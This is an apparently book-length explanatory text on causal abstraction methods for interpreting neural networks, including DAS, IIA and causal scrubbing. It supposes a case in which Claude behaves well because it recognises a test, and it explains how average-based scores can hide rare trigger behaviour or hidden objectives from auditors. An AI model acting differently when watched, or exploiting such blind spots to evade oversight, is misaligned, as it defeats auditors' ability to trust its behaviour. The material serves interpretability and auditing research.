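Geiger and colleagues brought constructive abstraction to neural networks in the 2021 paper. Their method states a hypothesis as an algorithm, looks for an alignment between the algorithm and the network, and checks that alignment with interchange interventions. They applied it to BERT, an early language model from Google, which they had trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The sentences combined words such as "every", "some" and "not" in awkward ways, and the rules that generated the correct answers had a tree structure, combining the meanings of small phrases into those of larger ones. BERT answered 88% of test questions correctly, and the interventions showed that it partly followed that tree structure. A simpler network, which answered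 46% correctly, showed no sign of following it.

### Directions instead of neurons

Constructive abstraction on neurons has a weakness because most neurons respond to several unrelated things. If the network stores s along a direction that involves many neurons, no group of neurons will contain only s.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show this with a tiny network that rotates its two inputs by 20 degrees. The same rotation can be applied to the adding network. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and the network computes s = a + b and c but stores them in this form:

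n₁ = s cos 20° − c sin 20°

n₂ = s sin 20° + c cos 20°

The next layer undoes the rotation and adds s to c. The neurons n₁ and n₂ are 1.79 and 3.85 on the base (1, 2, 3), and 5.38 and 11.54 on the source (4, 5, 9). Replacing n₁ alone gives about 8.1, and replacing n₂ alone gives about 15.9. Neither is 12, so a researcher who tried only neurons would conclude that the network doesn't follow P.

But it does follow P. The activation represents s along the direction (0.94, 0.34). If the researcher replaces only the component along that direction, the two neurons change to 7.43 and 5.90, and the network answers 12.

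A distributed abstraction is a constructive abstraction that holds after such a change of coordinates. Each variable of the algorithm has its own subspace (a line, a plane or a higher-dimensional equivalent), and these subspaces are at right angles to one another. A single neuron can contribute to several variables.

The original theory did not cover this case, because it handled only interventions that fix neurons at constants. Replacing s changes both neurons by amounts that leave c unchanged. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger and colleagues extended the theory to interventions that change a neuron's rule in a way that depends on the old rule. Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, have since shown that the exact, constructive and distributed versions are all special cases of one consistency equation. They add that researchers have not agreed on when to use each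 version.

### Distributed alignment search

A researcher doesn't know the direction (0.94, 0.34) in advance. In a real network, the activation has hundreds or thousands of entries and infinitely many possible subspaces. Geiger and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) along with distributed interventions. DAS finds a subspace by gradient descent, the same kind of step-by-step adjustment that trains the network.

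The researcher first chooses an algorithm, a variable in it, a place in the network, and a number of dimensions, k. DAS then repeats these steps:

1. Pick a base and a source, and use the algorithm to calculate the answer after the swap. For P with the inputs above, the target is 12.
2. Run the network on both inputs and record the two activations.
3. Replace the base activation's component in the current subspace with the source's component, and let the network finish.
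4. Compare the network's output with the target, and adjust the subspace slightly to bring them closer.

A matrix R represents the subspace. Its k columns are directions of length 1 at right angles to one another. The swap in the third step is

h → h_base + RRᵀ(h_source − h_base)

where RRᵀ keeps the part of a vector that lies in the subspace and discards the rest. The loss in the fourth step is the cross-entropy between the network's output and the target answer. Only R changes during training. The network's parameters stay fixed, and so does the algorithm. DAS therefore can't teach the network to add in a new order, but it does search for the subspace that makes the algorithm look best.

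The definition of abstraction allows R to be any invertible function, not just a rotation. However, a more flexible function makes a match easier to find and therefore less informative.

Geiger and colleagues tested DAS on a small network that takes four objects and decides whether the two pairs are alike, in the sense that both pairs match or neither does. The natural algorithm checks each pair and then compares the two results. With the best subspaces, the network agreed with this algorithm on 100% of swaps. A search over groups of neurons reached only 60%. (These scores come from the same swaps that trained the rotation, so they may flatter DAS somewhat.)

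They then checked whether the subspace for "the first pair matches" stored that fact or just the two objects, for a later layer to compare. They searched within it for a smaller subspace that represented the first object alone. Swaps in that smaller subspace agreed with the prediction about half the time, which is chance, so the network had apparently already computed the match and no longer stored the objects in the larger one.

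Geiger and colleagues got a different result when they trained BERT on pairs of sentences that differed in one word, such as "taxi" and "car". They found a subspace that behaved perfectly as the variable "the first word implies the second", but it could be split into one part for each word, with 97–98% agreement. At that point, BERT had stored the two words but not yet computed the relation between them.

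The adding network could have the same problem. If L stores a and b side by side without adding them, swapping L still gives 4 + 5 + 3 = 12 on every run. P is then an exact abstraction of the network, because the alignment map can add a and b when it translates L into s. Only swapping a alone within L would show that the network hadn't yet added the two numbers.

### Alpaca and GPT-2

DAS requires the researcher to choose the number of dimensions, and trying every value for a large model would take far too long. *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) introduced Boundless DAS, which also learns how many dimensions each variable needs. During training, a coordinate near the boundary of a subspace can come partly from the base and partly from the source. The boundary gradually sharpens until each coordinate comes entirely from one or the other.

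They used it on Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA trained to follow instructions. Until then, causal abstraction had been tried only on small models trained for one task. The prompt asked Alpaca to say yes only if an item cost between, for instance, 1.30 and 8.55 dollars, and then gave a price. Alpaca answered correctly about 85% of the time.

Wu and colleagues wrote four algorithms that would solve the task. The first has a variable for whether the price is above the lower limit, and the second adds one for whether it is below the upper limit. The third calculates the midpoint of the range and checks how far the price is from it, and the fourth passes the whole range to the final step as a single variable. To test the lower-limit variable, they could take a base prompt with the answer yes and a source prompt whose price was too low. After the swap, Alpaca should say no.

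The two algorithms that check limits agreed with Alpaca on about 85% of swaps or slightly more, which is as high as one could expect from a model that gets 15% of ordinary questions wrong. The other two peaked at about 72%. Random rotations gave about 50% for the first two and 60% for the others, so the gap between the good and bad hypotheses is larger when measured against these baselines.

Both algorithms passed, which is possible because the first is the second with one variable left out, and an abstraction can omit details. Passing the test shows that an algorithm is a correct simplification of the network on the cases tested, and several simplifications can be correct at once.

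In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) describe an experiment very similar to the adding example. They trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10, which it learned to do perfectly. They then used DAS at each of its 12 layers to look for a, b and c, the sum of each pair, and the full sum.

Each of the three numbers could be found separately up to layer 4, but only the full sum remained by layer 11. In between, a + b fitted better than b + c or a + c, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so at b it has access to a but not yet to c. P is therefore a better account of GPT-2 than Q.

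P is still not an exact account, because many of the swaps for a + b failed in the middle layers. GPT-2 seems to move gradually from representing separate numbers to representing the full sum, and Pîslar and colleagues infer that a single layer represents different quantities for different inputs. Trained networks typically match an algorithm only approximately, so researchers usually report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps on which the network's output matches the algorithm's. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (2019) and later work define forms of abstraction that allow a stated amount of error.

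Researchers have also used the method to study tasks that a language model learned without special training. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) applies DAS to a Llama model and concludes that the model uses ordinary base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts, whereas the small clock-arithmetic network added angles.

### Compared with ablation and steering

Ablation is a simpler intervention in which the researcher removes a state, usually by setting it to zero or its average, and measures how much worse the model performs. Zeroing L in the adding network would make most answers wrong whether L held a + b, b + c or only c, so the drop in accuracy would show that the network needs L but not which of these values L holds.

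Steering, as in the experiment that turned "rabbit" into "mouse", often tests a looser prediction, and the researcher can keep raising the steering strength until the output changes.

An interchange intervention has to produce the particular answer that the explanation predicts, and the source input sets the intervention's strength. A wrong explanation is also unlikely to pass by chance on a million pairs. Some of those pairs test whether the answer stays the same. With the source (2, 1, 9), a + b is 3, just as it is for the base (1, 2, 3), so under P the answer should remain 6 even though all three source numbers are different. If L held b + c, the answer would be 11. Swaps like this one can rule out that a state also carries something the explanation leaves out, at least for anything that affects the answer. Ablation and steering can't rule this out by showing that the state has an effect.

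The same requirement rules out states that carry information a probe can read but the network doesn't use. Swapping such a state would leave every answer unchanged, so the state would fail the test if the algorithm predicted a different answer for any swap.

### Someone has to supply the algorithm

These tests require a candidate algorithm. Geiger and colleagues suggest taking candidates from linguistics and cognitive science, which works well for tasks that people have already analysed. For three-number addition, the list of plausible candidates is short, although Pîslar and colleagues note that the full list is infinite for any task because one can always add useless steps.

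An algorithm can pass the test without explaining how the network works. One with no intermediate steps, which maps inputs directly to the right answers, passes perfectly on any network that gets the answers right. Pîslar and colleagues call this the trivial model. A failed test is not very informative either if the search for an alignment was poor, and Wu and colleagues warn that this could easily be the reason when DAS finds none.

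The need to specify an algorithm in advance is a serious obstacle for the most important safety questions. Suppose an auditor suspects that Claude declined to blackmail the engineer because it recognised a test. The auditor would have to define a variable such as "this is a test", list its possible values, and state how it combines with everything else to produce the decision. They would also need pairs of prompts that differ in this variable and, ideally, in nothing else that affects the decision. There is no accepted algorithm for such decisions. Sparse autoencoders and natural language autoencoders don't need one, and they could suggest which variables to include, but the auditor would still have to work out the rules that connect the variables.

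## Approximate abstraction and how much disagreement it allows

A single wrong answer in a million swaps refutes an exact abstraction, and trained networks almost always give at least one. Training rewards correct outputs but doesn't require a network's internal states to match the variables of a short algorithm, so a state that mostly holds a + b may also carry traces of c, or may hold a + b only for some inputs. A network that makes mistakes, as Alpaca did on the price questions, also can't exactly match an algorithm that is always right.

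*Approximate Causal Abstraction* argues that high-level models are generally only approximate, and gives the ideal gas law as an example. Real gases deviate from this law, but it is still very useful for predicting and controlling them. For neural networks, the practical question is therefore how far an algorithm can disagree with the network and still count as an explanation.

### Worst-case and average disagreement

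Exact abstraction requires the two routes, through the network and through the algorithm, to end at the same place. Approximate abstraction measures the distance between the two endpoints. For an input x and an intervention i, this is

gap(x, i) = distance between τ(N(x; i)) and A(τ(x); ω(i))

In *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern call the algorithm an α-approximate abstraction if the gap never exceeds α:

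max over x and i of gap(x, i) ≤ α

With α = 0, this is exact abstraction again. They also give a version for cases where some inputs are more likely than others. It averages over inputs, weighted by their probability p(x), but still takes the worst intervention:

max over i of [sum over x of p(x) × gap(x, i)] ≤ α

Another version replaces the average with the probability that the gap reaches some threshold, which suits a researcher who can tolerate small errors but not large ones. A further version averages over the different ways of carrying out the same high-level intervention. For example, superheating one corner of a room and freezing the rest could set the room to 70°F, but real heaters don't work like that, so a good model of the room should not fail because of this case.

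An example from Geiger and colleagues shows how much the choice of measure matters. Suppose a network adds two whole numbers correctly, and the proposed algorithm rounds each number down to a multiple of 10 before adding. Its output is compared with the true sum, also rounded down. For 14 + 3, both are 10. For 17 + 5, the algorithm gives 10, but the true sum, 22, rounds down to 20. The algorithm is off by 10 whenever the last digits add up to 10 or more, which happens for 45 of the 100 combinations of last digits. The worst gap is therefore 10, the average gap is 4.5, and the algorithm is right 55% of the time.

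The researcher also chooses the distance. A distance that gives no weight to some variable will never register an error in it.

Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is one particular set of choices. The gap is 0 if the final outputs match and 1 if they don't, and the score is the average over a set of n pairs, each with a base b and a source s:

IIA = (1/n) × sum over pairs (b, s) of match(b, s)

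where match(b, s) is 1 if network and algorithm give the same output after the swap, and 0 otherwise. IIA thus averages over interventions as well as inputs. It also ignores everything except the output. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) points out that even a perfect IIA doesn't establish causal abstraction in the general sense, because the intermediate variables may still be inconsistent.

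Average distance and IIA are related when the "algorithm" is itself a smaller network. Both networks then give each possible answer a numerical score, called a logit, and choose the answer with the highest. Suppose the original network's top logit always leads the next by at least γ after a swap, and let m be the average squared difference between the two networks' logits. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) proves that

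IIA ≥ 1 − 4m/γ²

If the lead is at least 2 and m is 0.1, IIA is at least 0.9. This is because the chosen answer can change only if some logit differs by at least half the lead, and differences that large must be rare when the average difference is small.

Approximating in two steps is riskier. Suppose researchers replace a network with a similar one, whose states are always within α of the original's, and then find an algorithm that describes the replacement exactly. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* shows that the algorithm is guaranteed only to be within kα of the original, where k is the largest factor by which a difference between network states can grow when measured in the algorithm's variables. This factor can be large, as in the two-part activation discussed earlier, where a small error in part B could reverse the answer. An algorithm that describes a transcoder-based replacement model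 exactly can therefore describe the original poorly, even if the replacement's reconstruction error is small.

### How the choice of pairs sets the score

Suppose an algorithm contains a yes-or-no variable that is "yes" on 90% of inputs, and the answer changes whenever the variable does. A researcher claims that a certain group of neurons holds this variable, but in fact those neurons have no effect on anything. Swapping them leaves every answer unchanged. If the researcher draws bases and sources at random, the two will have the same value with probability

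0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82

On those pairs the algorithm predicts that nothing will change, and nothing does. The claim is completely false and has an IIA of 0.82.

| Pairs used in the test | IIA of a swap that does nothing |
|---|---|
| Drawn at random | 0.82 |
| Half with the same value, half with different values | 0.50 |
| Only pairs with different values | 0 |

An explanation could score 0.9 on the random pairs even if more than half of the swaps that should change the answer failed. The swaps that should change nothing contribute 0.82 if they all succeed, so the others need to contribute only 0.08 out of a possible 0.18.

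Using only pairs with different values has the opposite weakness. If the network can only answer yes or no, an intervention that always flips the answer would score 1, regardless of what it did to the network's state. A good test needs both kinds of pair, and researchers should report how many of each they used.

Chance agreement also depends on how many answers are possible. In the network that adds three digits, suppose the neurons L hold a + b but a researcher claims they hold b + c. On random pairs, the false claim predicts the right sum 6.7% of the time. If the network reported only whether the sum was odd or even, the same claim would be right 50% of the time. This is why the random rotations that Wu and colleagues tried on Alpaca are a useful baseline.

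The problem is worst for rare behaviour. Suppose a model misbehaves on 1 input in 10,000, and the proposed algorithm leaves out the trigger but is right about everything else. Only about 2 random pairs in 10,000 include a triggered input, so the algorithm scores at least 0.9998. A researcher who tests 1,000 random pairs has an 18% chance of including at least one of them. Loss recovered is also an average, so it has the same weakness.

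The worst-case definition would penalise the omission, because a single triggered pair raises the maximum gap to the full distance between normal behaviour and misbehaviour. But researchers can't calculate that maximum for a language model, because the model accepts too many inputs. The largest gap in a sample shows only that the true maximum is at least that large. More precise statistics wouldn't help much either. Methods such as those in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) address the reliability of a measured score, and here the true average is 0.9998.

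A researcher who knew the trigger could put a triggered input in half of the pairs, which could lower the score to about 0.5. An auditor looking for a hidden objective usually does not know the trigger.

### What a score of 0.9 leaves open

Even with well-chosen pairs, quite different networks can get the same score. Suppose again that a researcher claims L holds a + b in the adding network, and about nine in ten swaps succeed.

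The failures could be noise. Perhaps the swap slightly disturbs another part of the state, and the answer is wrong on a tenth of the pairs with no particular pattern.

The algorithm could also be wrong about what a variable contains. Suppose 5% of inputs contain a flag that makes the network double its answer, and L carries this flag along with a + b. The proposed algorithm reads the flag directly from the input, so it gives the right answer when there is no intervention. After a swap, however, the network uses the source's flag while the algorithm uses the base's. They disagree when exactly one of the two inputs has the flag, which is 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5% of random pairs, so IIA is about 0.905.

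The network may also use a different algorithm on some inputs. If L holds b + c instead of a + b on 5% of inputs, swaps succeed reliably only when both inputs come from the other 95%. If we ignore other swaps that succeed by coincidence, IIA is 0.95² = 0.9025.

The pattern of failures can distinguish these cases. If the missing variable is a flag, swaps between two flagged inputs succeed. If the network follows a different algorithm on those inputs, swaps between them fail too. Failures caused by noise aren't concentrated in any group of inputs. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) uses such patterns by looking for regions of the input space where swaps succeed for every variable of the algorithm, rather than giving a single score for the whole space.

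For safety, the kind of disagreement matters more than the score. Scattered noise is probably harmless, but a flag that changes the model's behaviour on 5% of inputs may be exactly what the auditor is looking for. Geiger and colleagues suggest that safety may require a perfectly faithful explanation for some kinds of input and a looser one for others. That seems more sensible than a single threshold, provided that someone can identify the important inputs in advance.

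### Different algorithms for different inputs

Pîslar and colleagues ask whether an analysis in which 70% of swaps succeed is mostly successful or completely misleading. They propose a combined causal model, which assigns each input to one of several algorithms instead of using one algorithm for every input. For example, it might assign inputs with a small a to an algorithm that computes a + b first, and inputs with a larger a to one that computes b + c first.

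Some inputs go to the trivial model, which has no intermediate steps. This creates a trade-off, because assigning every input to it would give a perfect IIA but no information. Pîslar and colleagues therefore also report strength, the share of inputs assigned to an algorithm other than the trivial model.

To find the assignment, they first test swaps between every pair of inputs, in both directions, under each candidate algorithm. Each pair receives a weight of 1 if both swaps succeed, 0.5 if one does and 0 if neither does. For each algorithm, they rank the inputs by how well each swaps with the others, then add them to a group one at a time as long as the average weight within the group stays above a chosen threshold. They assign the largest group to its algorithm and repeat the process with the remaining inputs.

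They tried this on layer 7 of the GPT-2 small model they had trained to add three numbers, where no partial sum fitted perfectly. At thresholds of 0.9 and above, combinations explained more inputs than any of their members alone.

They also trained GPT-2 small to evaluate logical expressions such as "not (not X and Y)", with 64 possible inputs. Layer 10 might hold the value of X, the instruction to negate it, the value after that negation, or the value after the outer "not" as well. When they required every swap to succeed, none of these accounts covered more than about half of the inputs. A combination of two covered 75%. The best combination, in which layer 10 holds the instruction to negate X on some inputs and the fully negated value on others, covered 88%.

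At a threshold of 0.8, each account alone covered all 64 inputs. A researcher who accepted an IIA of 0.8 could therefore have defended any of them, including accounts that disagree about whether the network has negated X yet. Much as with the swap that does nothing, an explanation can be right most of the time for poor reasons because there are only two possible answers.

The high scores for combinations also need caution because the same swaps are used to assign inputs to each algorithm and to measure how well it fits them, so some of the fit comes from selection. The result is also a list of inputs rather than a rule, so it can't be used to predict how the network will treat an input outside the list. But the method does identify the inputs that no candidate explains. In the logical task, an auditor could examine the remaining 12% directly, whereas an overall IIA would only count their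 failures.

### Causal scrubbing

An interchange intervention usually changes a variable and checks whether the answer changes as predicted. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) instead tests the many differences between inputs that an explanation implies should not matter. The researcher varies all of them at once and checks whether the network still performs well.

In the adding network, P claims that L holds a + b and that another group of neurons, M, holds c. A test of P on the input (1, 2, 3), whose sum is 6, goes as follows:

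1. Replace the state of L with its state on a random input whose first two numbers also add up to 3, such as (3, 0, 8).
2. Replace the state of M with its state on a random input whose third number is 3, such as (7, 7, 3).
3. Replace every part of the state that P doesn't mention with its state on a completely random input.
4. Let the network finish its computation.

If P is right, the network still outputs 6. If L instead held b + c and M held a, the network would add 8 and 7 and output 15. When an explanation has several steps, the procedure works backwards from the output and makes such replacements at every step.

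The replacements are real activations because the claim being tested is usually that a component carries no relevant information about this particular input. Setting the component to zero would test a different claim, because a network may rely on the component's value being within its usual range even if it doesn't matter which value in that range occurs.

The score is the share of the network's performance that remains. For a small network that checked whether brackets were balanced, 100% was the untouched network's loss and 0% was the loss after randomly shuffling the correct answers. Redwood Research's explanation had three parts. One covered which attention heads (the separate units within an attention layer) mattered and what each checked, and the other two covered how those heads made their checks.

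| Parts of the explanation tested | Performance that survived |
|---|---|
| Which heads matter, and how two of them count brackets | 88% |
| Which heads matter, and how the third checks nesting | 84% |
| All of it | 72% |

More detailed explanations permit more replacements, so they have more chances to fail. This resembles the trade-off that Pîslar and colleagues found between strength and faithfulness.

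Another test concerned induction, in which a language model finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts whatever followed it. A simple and popular account of how two attention heads do this preserved only 35% of a two-layer model's performance on text where induction was likely to help. Redwood Research raised this to 86% by letting the heads compare three consecutive tokens instead of one and by adding several pathways that the simple account had left out. The improvement is a good argument for the method, since the original account was plausible and might have passed a looser test.

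### What each test detects

Causal scrubbing is better than the usual IIA test at testing claims that something doesn't matter, because the IIA test leaves everything outside the swapped state at its value from the base input. Suppose an explanation is right that L holds a + b but wrong about which neurons store c. Swapping only L would never reveal the mistake, because the neurons that actually store c keep their values. Causal scrubbing replaces those values with ones from a random input, and the network starts giving wrong answers. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* notes that most existing tests of causal abstraction accept the researcher's choice of variables without checking that the excluded ones are inactive.

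It also deals better with the neurons that did nothing. Replacing them would be harmless, but the test would also replace the neurons that held the variable, because they are irrelevant according to the explanation. The network would still be right on 82% of inputs by chance. Shuffling the correct answers would also give 82%, so the share of performance that survived would be zero.

IIA is better than causal scrubbing at testing what the algorithm does with its variables. Causal scrubbing uses a variable only to decide which inputs count as equivalent, and never uses the algorithm's output. An explanation that correctly located a + b and c but had the network multiplying them would pass causal scrubbing, because every permitted replacement leaves both values unchanged. IIA would reject it, because after the swap from (4, 5, 9) into (1, 2, 3), the network outputs 12 and the algorithm predicts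 27.

Jenner, Garriga-alonso and Zverev (2023) likewise conclude in *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods* that each approach accepts some explanations that another rejects. It would be sensible to run both tests, since their weaknesses only partly overlap. Neither test can distinguish between two properties that always occur together in the data. If every French text in the data set were a legal text and every legal text were French, each test would give the same result for "this is French" as for "this is legal".

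### Objections to causal scrubbing

Averages can hide errors that cancel. Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues (2023), in *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, built a network that should add a list of numbers, the last of which is always +1 or −1. The network adds them all and then wrongly adds 2. One false explanation is that the network ignores the last number. Causal scrubbing replaces that number at random, which corrects the network's error a quarter of the time, doubles it to 4 a quarter of the time and leaves it at 2 otherwise. The average error is still 2, so the explanation appears to preserve 100% of performance. Comparing the error on each input before and after the replacement would show that the explanation is false.

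Redwood Research acknowledges a related problem with components that suppress a rule of thumb where it doesn't apply. On a data set where the rule always applies, these components only worsen the network's performance, so an explanation that leaves them out can look better than it should.

The procedure can also be hard to use in practice because it needs other inputs with exactly the same value of each variable, and if the explanation is detailed, there may be none. Continuous variables are difficult to match because nearly equal values don't count. The computation required can also grow exponentially with the size of the explanation.

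The more basic difficulty is knowing what the score means. Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop the method, wrote a few months later that he had thought he could interpret the numbers and had been wrong. He could not say whether an explanation with a low score was mostly right with small omissions or basically wrong. Pîslar and colleagues raise the same question about an IIA of 70%. Shlegeris proposed judging explanations by whether they help with a further task, such as finding inputs that cause the model to make mistakes. He later said that the results had helped persuade Redwood to stop working on interpretability, and that other researchers had little incentive to adopt a test that made their explanations look bad.

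That pessimism is reasonable as a judgement of the explanations then available, but a low score is also useful. From the 35% for induction, the researchers could tell that something was missing and, later, that they had found part of it. High scores are more worrying for safety, because they can hide rare behaviour. The full explanation of the bracket network mixes up to 51 inputs in one run. If these were independent random draws, a trigger found on 1 input in 10,000 would appear in about 0.5% of runs, some 25 times as often as in random pairs but still far too rarely to stand out when 28% of performance is already missing.

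Redwood Research suggests letting an adversary refine the explanation in whatever way changes the score most, to expose important omissions. The test then measures something closer to worst-case disagreement than average disagreement. An adversary might well find the trigger if it occurs in the data set, but the replacements can only come from inputs that somebody has collected.

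## How flexible the match between network and algorithm may be

The tests described so far assign each variable of the algorithm to a group of neurons or, in distributed alignment search (DAS), to a subspace. The definition of causal abstraction is much more permissive because it lets a researcher first recode the activation with any invertible function.

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Denis Sutter, Julian Minder and colleagues proved that if any function may be used to match a network to an algorithm, then under fairly mild assumptions every algorithm for a task is a perfect abstraction of every network that solves it. In the adding network, P (which adds a and b first) and Q (which adds b and c first) would then both pass every interchange intervention, whichever one the network follows.

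### Five assumptions

The theorem assumes that:

1. The possible inputs form a list, which may be infinitely long. Texts qualify, and so do digital images of a fixed size.
2. Two different inputs never produce the same activation, at any layer.
3. At every layer, each possible answer has some activation that would make the rest of the network give it. This activation needn't come from a real input.
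4. The network has room for the algorithm, with a neuron for each variable, layers that follow the order of the steps, and at least one spare neuron per layer.
5. The network gives the right answer to every input.

Sutter and colleagues prove that the second assumption almost certainly holds for a randomly initialised transformer, the type of network behind most language models, if its numbers have unlimited precision. They also ran 1.28 million inputs through a small trained network and found no two that produced the same activations. These results may be surprising, since one might expect a network to discard information it doesn't need. The third assumption can fail in theory for language models, which choose among a very large number of tokens, but it seems to hold in practice.

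### A map that contains the algorithm

Suppose the adding network follows P, and a researcher wants to show that it follows Q. Because each input produces a different activation, the researcher can recode the activations so that each coordinate alone is a serial number for the entire input. The researcher then labels one coordinate t, the variable that Q uses for b + c. The serial number in that coordinate identifies the input and therefore determines t. If the input is (4, 5, 9), for example, t is 5 + 9 = 14.

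The researcher now swaps t from the source (4, 5, 9) into the base (1, 2, 3). The recoded activation then has the source's serial number in one coordinate and the base's in all the others. This mixture never occurs on an ordinary run, so the researcher can choose which real activation it stands for. Q predicts 1 + 14 = 15. By the third assumption, some activation makes the network output 15, so the researcher defines the map to turn the mixture into that activation, and the network outputs 15 as predicted.

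If the three numbers range from 0 to 9, there are a million pairs of base and source, and the researcher has to make this choice for all but the 1,000 in which base and source are the same. Each mixture needs its own activation, because the map must be invertible. There are always enough activations, since any activation that clearly produces the answer 15 has infinitely many close neighbours that do the same. For algorithms with several steps, the proof repeats the construction layer by layer.

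The same method would make P pass, with 12 in place of 15. Because the map computes b + c, a perfect score shows only that the network keeps its inputs distinct and can produce every answer.

Philosophers have long debated similar "triviality arguments", according to which even a rock carries out every computation if we can label its physical states however we like. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite both this literature and the new theorem in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*.

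The theorem guarantees that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from a limited number of swaps or that a learned map would work on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues compare their construction to extreme overfitting, because it requires perfect information about the network and its activations.

### What learned maps can do

Sutter and colleagues tested whether the problem arises in practice by training maps of increasing complexity and scoring them on held-out swaps. The simplest maps assigned variables to neurons, the next simplest used a rotation, as DAS does, and the most complex were invertible neural networks.

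One task, taken from the original tests of DAS, was to decide whether two pairs of objects are alike. With rotations, the algorithm that checks each pair and then compares the results fitted the third layer of a small trained network much worse than the earlier layers, which suggested that the network no longer used the separate results for each pair by that layer. With non-linear maps, the algorithm fitted all three layers almost perfectly. The most complex map reached an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of over 80% even on untrained, randomly initialised networks.

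The non-linear maps did not reach a high IIA for every algorithm. For one that passes the first object itself to the final step, IIA stayed at about 50%, even though the theorem suggests that a perfect map exists. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on only 1,000 swaps, it scored over 99% on those swaps, but a map trained on 1.28 million couldn't get above 55% even on its training data. They think the second map was too small to learn the very complicated function that the proof describes.

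In the most informative experiment, Sutter and colleagues trained some networks to use one algorithm and others to use a second algorithm that always gives the same answer. Each input was three pairs of objects, and the answer was yes if the first two pairs both matched or the last two did. The first algorithm evaluates these two conditions separately. The second checks whether the middle pair matches and whether at least one of the other pairs does.

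With a rotation, the correct algorithm had near-perfect IIA at the layer where the researchers had trained it into the network, while the wrong one scored about 75% in the first kind of network and 65% in the second. With a non-linear map, the difference almost disappeared, so a researcher using that map could not have told which algorithm a network had learned.

Sutter and colleagues found the same thing in language models. They tested four Pythia models, with 31 million to 410 million parameters, on a task called indirect object identification. In a sentence such as "Anna and Ben were at the market, and Ben gave a melon to", the model should continue with "Anna". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second. Swapping its value should change the answer to the other name.

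Only the two larger models learned this task, but non-linear maps aligned the algorithm with all four. IIA was perfect for randomly initialised models of every size, and it fell slightly after training in the two small models. Sutter and colleagues also followed the largest model through training. It began to do the task at around step 3,000, but an eight-layer non-linear map had near-perfect IIA at every stage, including before training. The IIA of a linear map rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy and came close to perfect only at the end.

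These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. A randomly initialised Pythia model can't identify an indirect object, so the map must have learned to do part of the task.

### Linear maps can miss a true explanation

Allowing only linear maps, the obvious response, can make a correct explanation fail. Suppose a network stores an algorithm's variables X₁ and X₂ using a recoding that Zaghw and colleagues gave as an example, where Y₁ records whether X₁ and X₂ differ and Y₂ equals X₂. Later layers can compute X₁ from Y₁ and Y₂ and use it.

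| | X₁ | X₂ | What the network stores (Y₁, Y₂) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) |
| Source | 1 | 1 | (0, 1) |
| Base with X₁ from the source | 1 | 0 | (1, 0) |

The stored states of base and source differ only in Y₂. Swapping Y₁ changes nothing, and swapping Y₂ gives (0, 1), which also changes X₂. Swapping along a slanted direction doesn't give (1, 0) either. A linear search would therefore find no separate variable X₁ in the network, although the network stores and uses it.

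This non-linearity is stronger than that of the circle on which some models represent the days of the week. A linear map can handle the circle by assigning the whole plane that contains it to one variable. But Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some networks, including recurrent networks trained on sequences, store information in ways that linear methods miss.

They call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. Linear maps may miss variables that the network uses, while unrestricted maps can find variables that it doesn't use. Even a linear search can produce false positives, because it can find a direction that gives the predicted answer through the wrong mechanism.

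Researchers had a similar dispute about how powerful a probe should be. A weak probe may miss information in the network, while a powerful one may itself compute the property or memorise the right labels, so its accuracy is little evidence of how the network encodes the property. Sutter and colleagues list several proposed remedies, such as controlling for how much a probe can memorise or penalising its complexity, and say that the debate was never settled.

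Changing a state that the network doesn't use can't change the answer, so interventions should rule out explanations that rely on such states. An unrestricted map removes this protection because it also determines which activation goes back into the network, and training can make it insert whatever activation produces the required answer.

### New inputs, simpler maps and random networks

One way to detect such a map is to test it on inputs that differ from the training data in a relevant way. In the main Pythia experiment, the test sentences were new but could contain names from the training sentences. When Sutter and colleagues used test sentences with none of the training names, non-linear maps no longer worked on the randomly initialised model. The non-linear maps still had perfect IIA on the trained model, where linear maps did reasonably well.

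This is a good reason to insist on such tests, but they have to be chosen carefully. The maps that reached 80% on random networks had also been scored on fresh inputs from the same distribution as the training inputs. The maps that made both algorithms fit the networks with three pairs of objects had been too. New inputs can reveal that a map has memorised particular names, but they are less useful for detecting a map that has learned a general rule for imitating the wrong algorithm.

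Another proposal is to penalize complex maps. For the largest Pythia model, one- and two-layer maps reached a perfect IIA only as training advanced, whereas the eight-layer map reached it even when the model was untrained. The simplest map that worked therefore became simpler as the model learned the task, which is informative. But nobody has a principled way to decide how much extra IIA justifies an extra layer. Sutter and colleagues lean towards the linear explanation in this case but admit that they can't formally justify the preference. They recommend deciding case by case.

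A theorem from Zaghw and colleagues suggests a firmer limit on how flexible the match may be. They consider abstractions in which each variable has its own block of coordinates. Recoding each block with an invertible function, linear or not, or moving coordinates to new positions preserves every such abstraction, as long as the map from blocks to variables changes to match. Any other recoding breaks at least one of these abstractions.

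In an interchange intervention, swapping a whole block inserts the same numbers into the network, however the researcher describes the block's contents. A non-linear function within a block therefore can't raise the IIA, and the extra power of an unrestricted map comes entirely from mixing blocks. Researchers could fix the blocks in advance and ignore linearity inside them, but they would still have to justify their choice of blocks. They would also still miss X₁ in the example above, where each coordinate is its own block.

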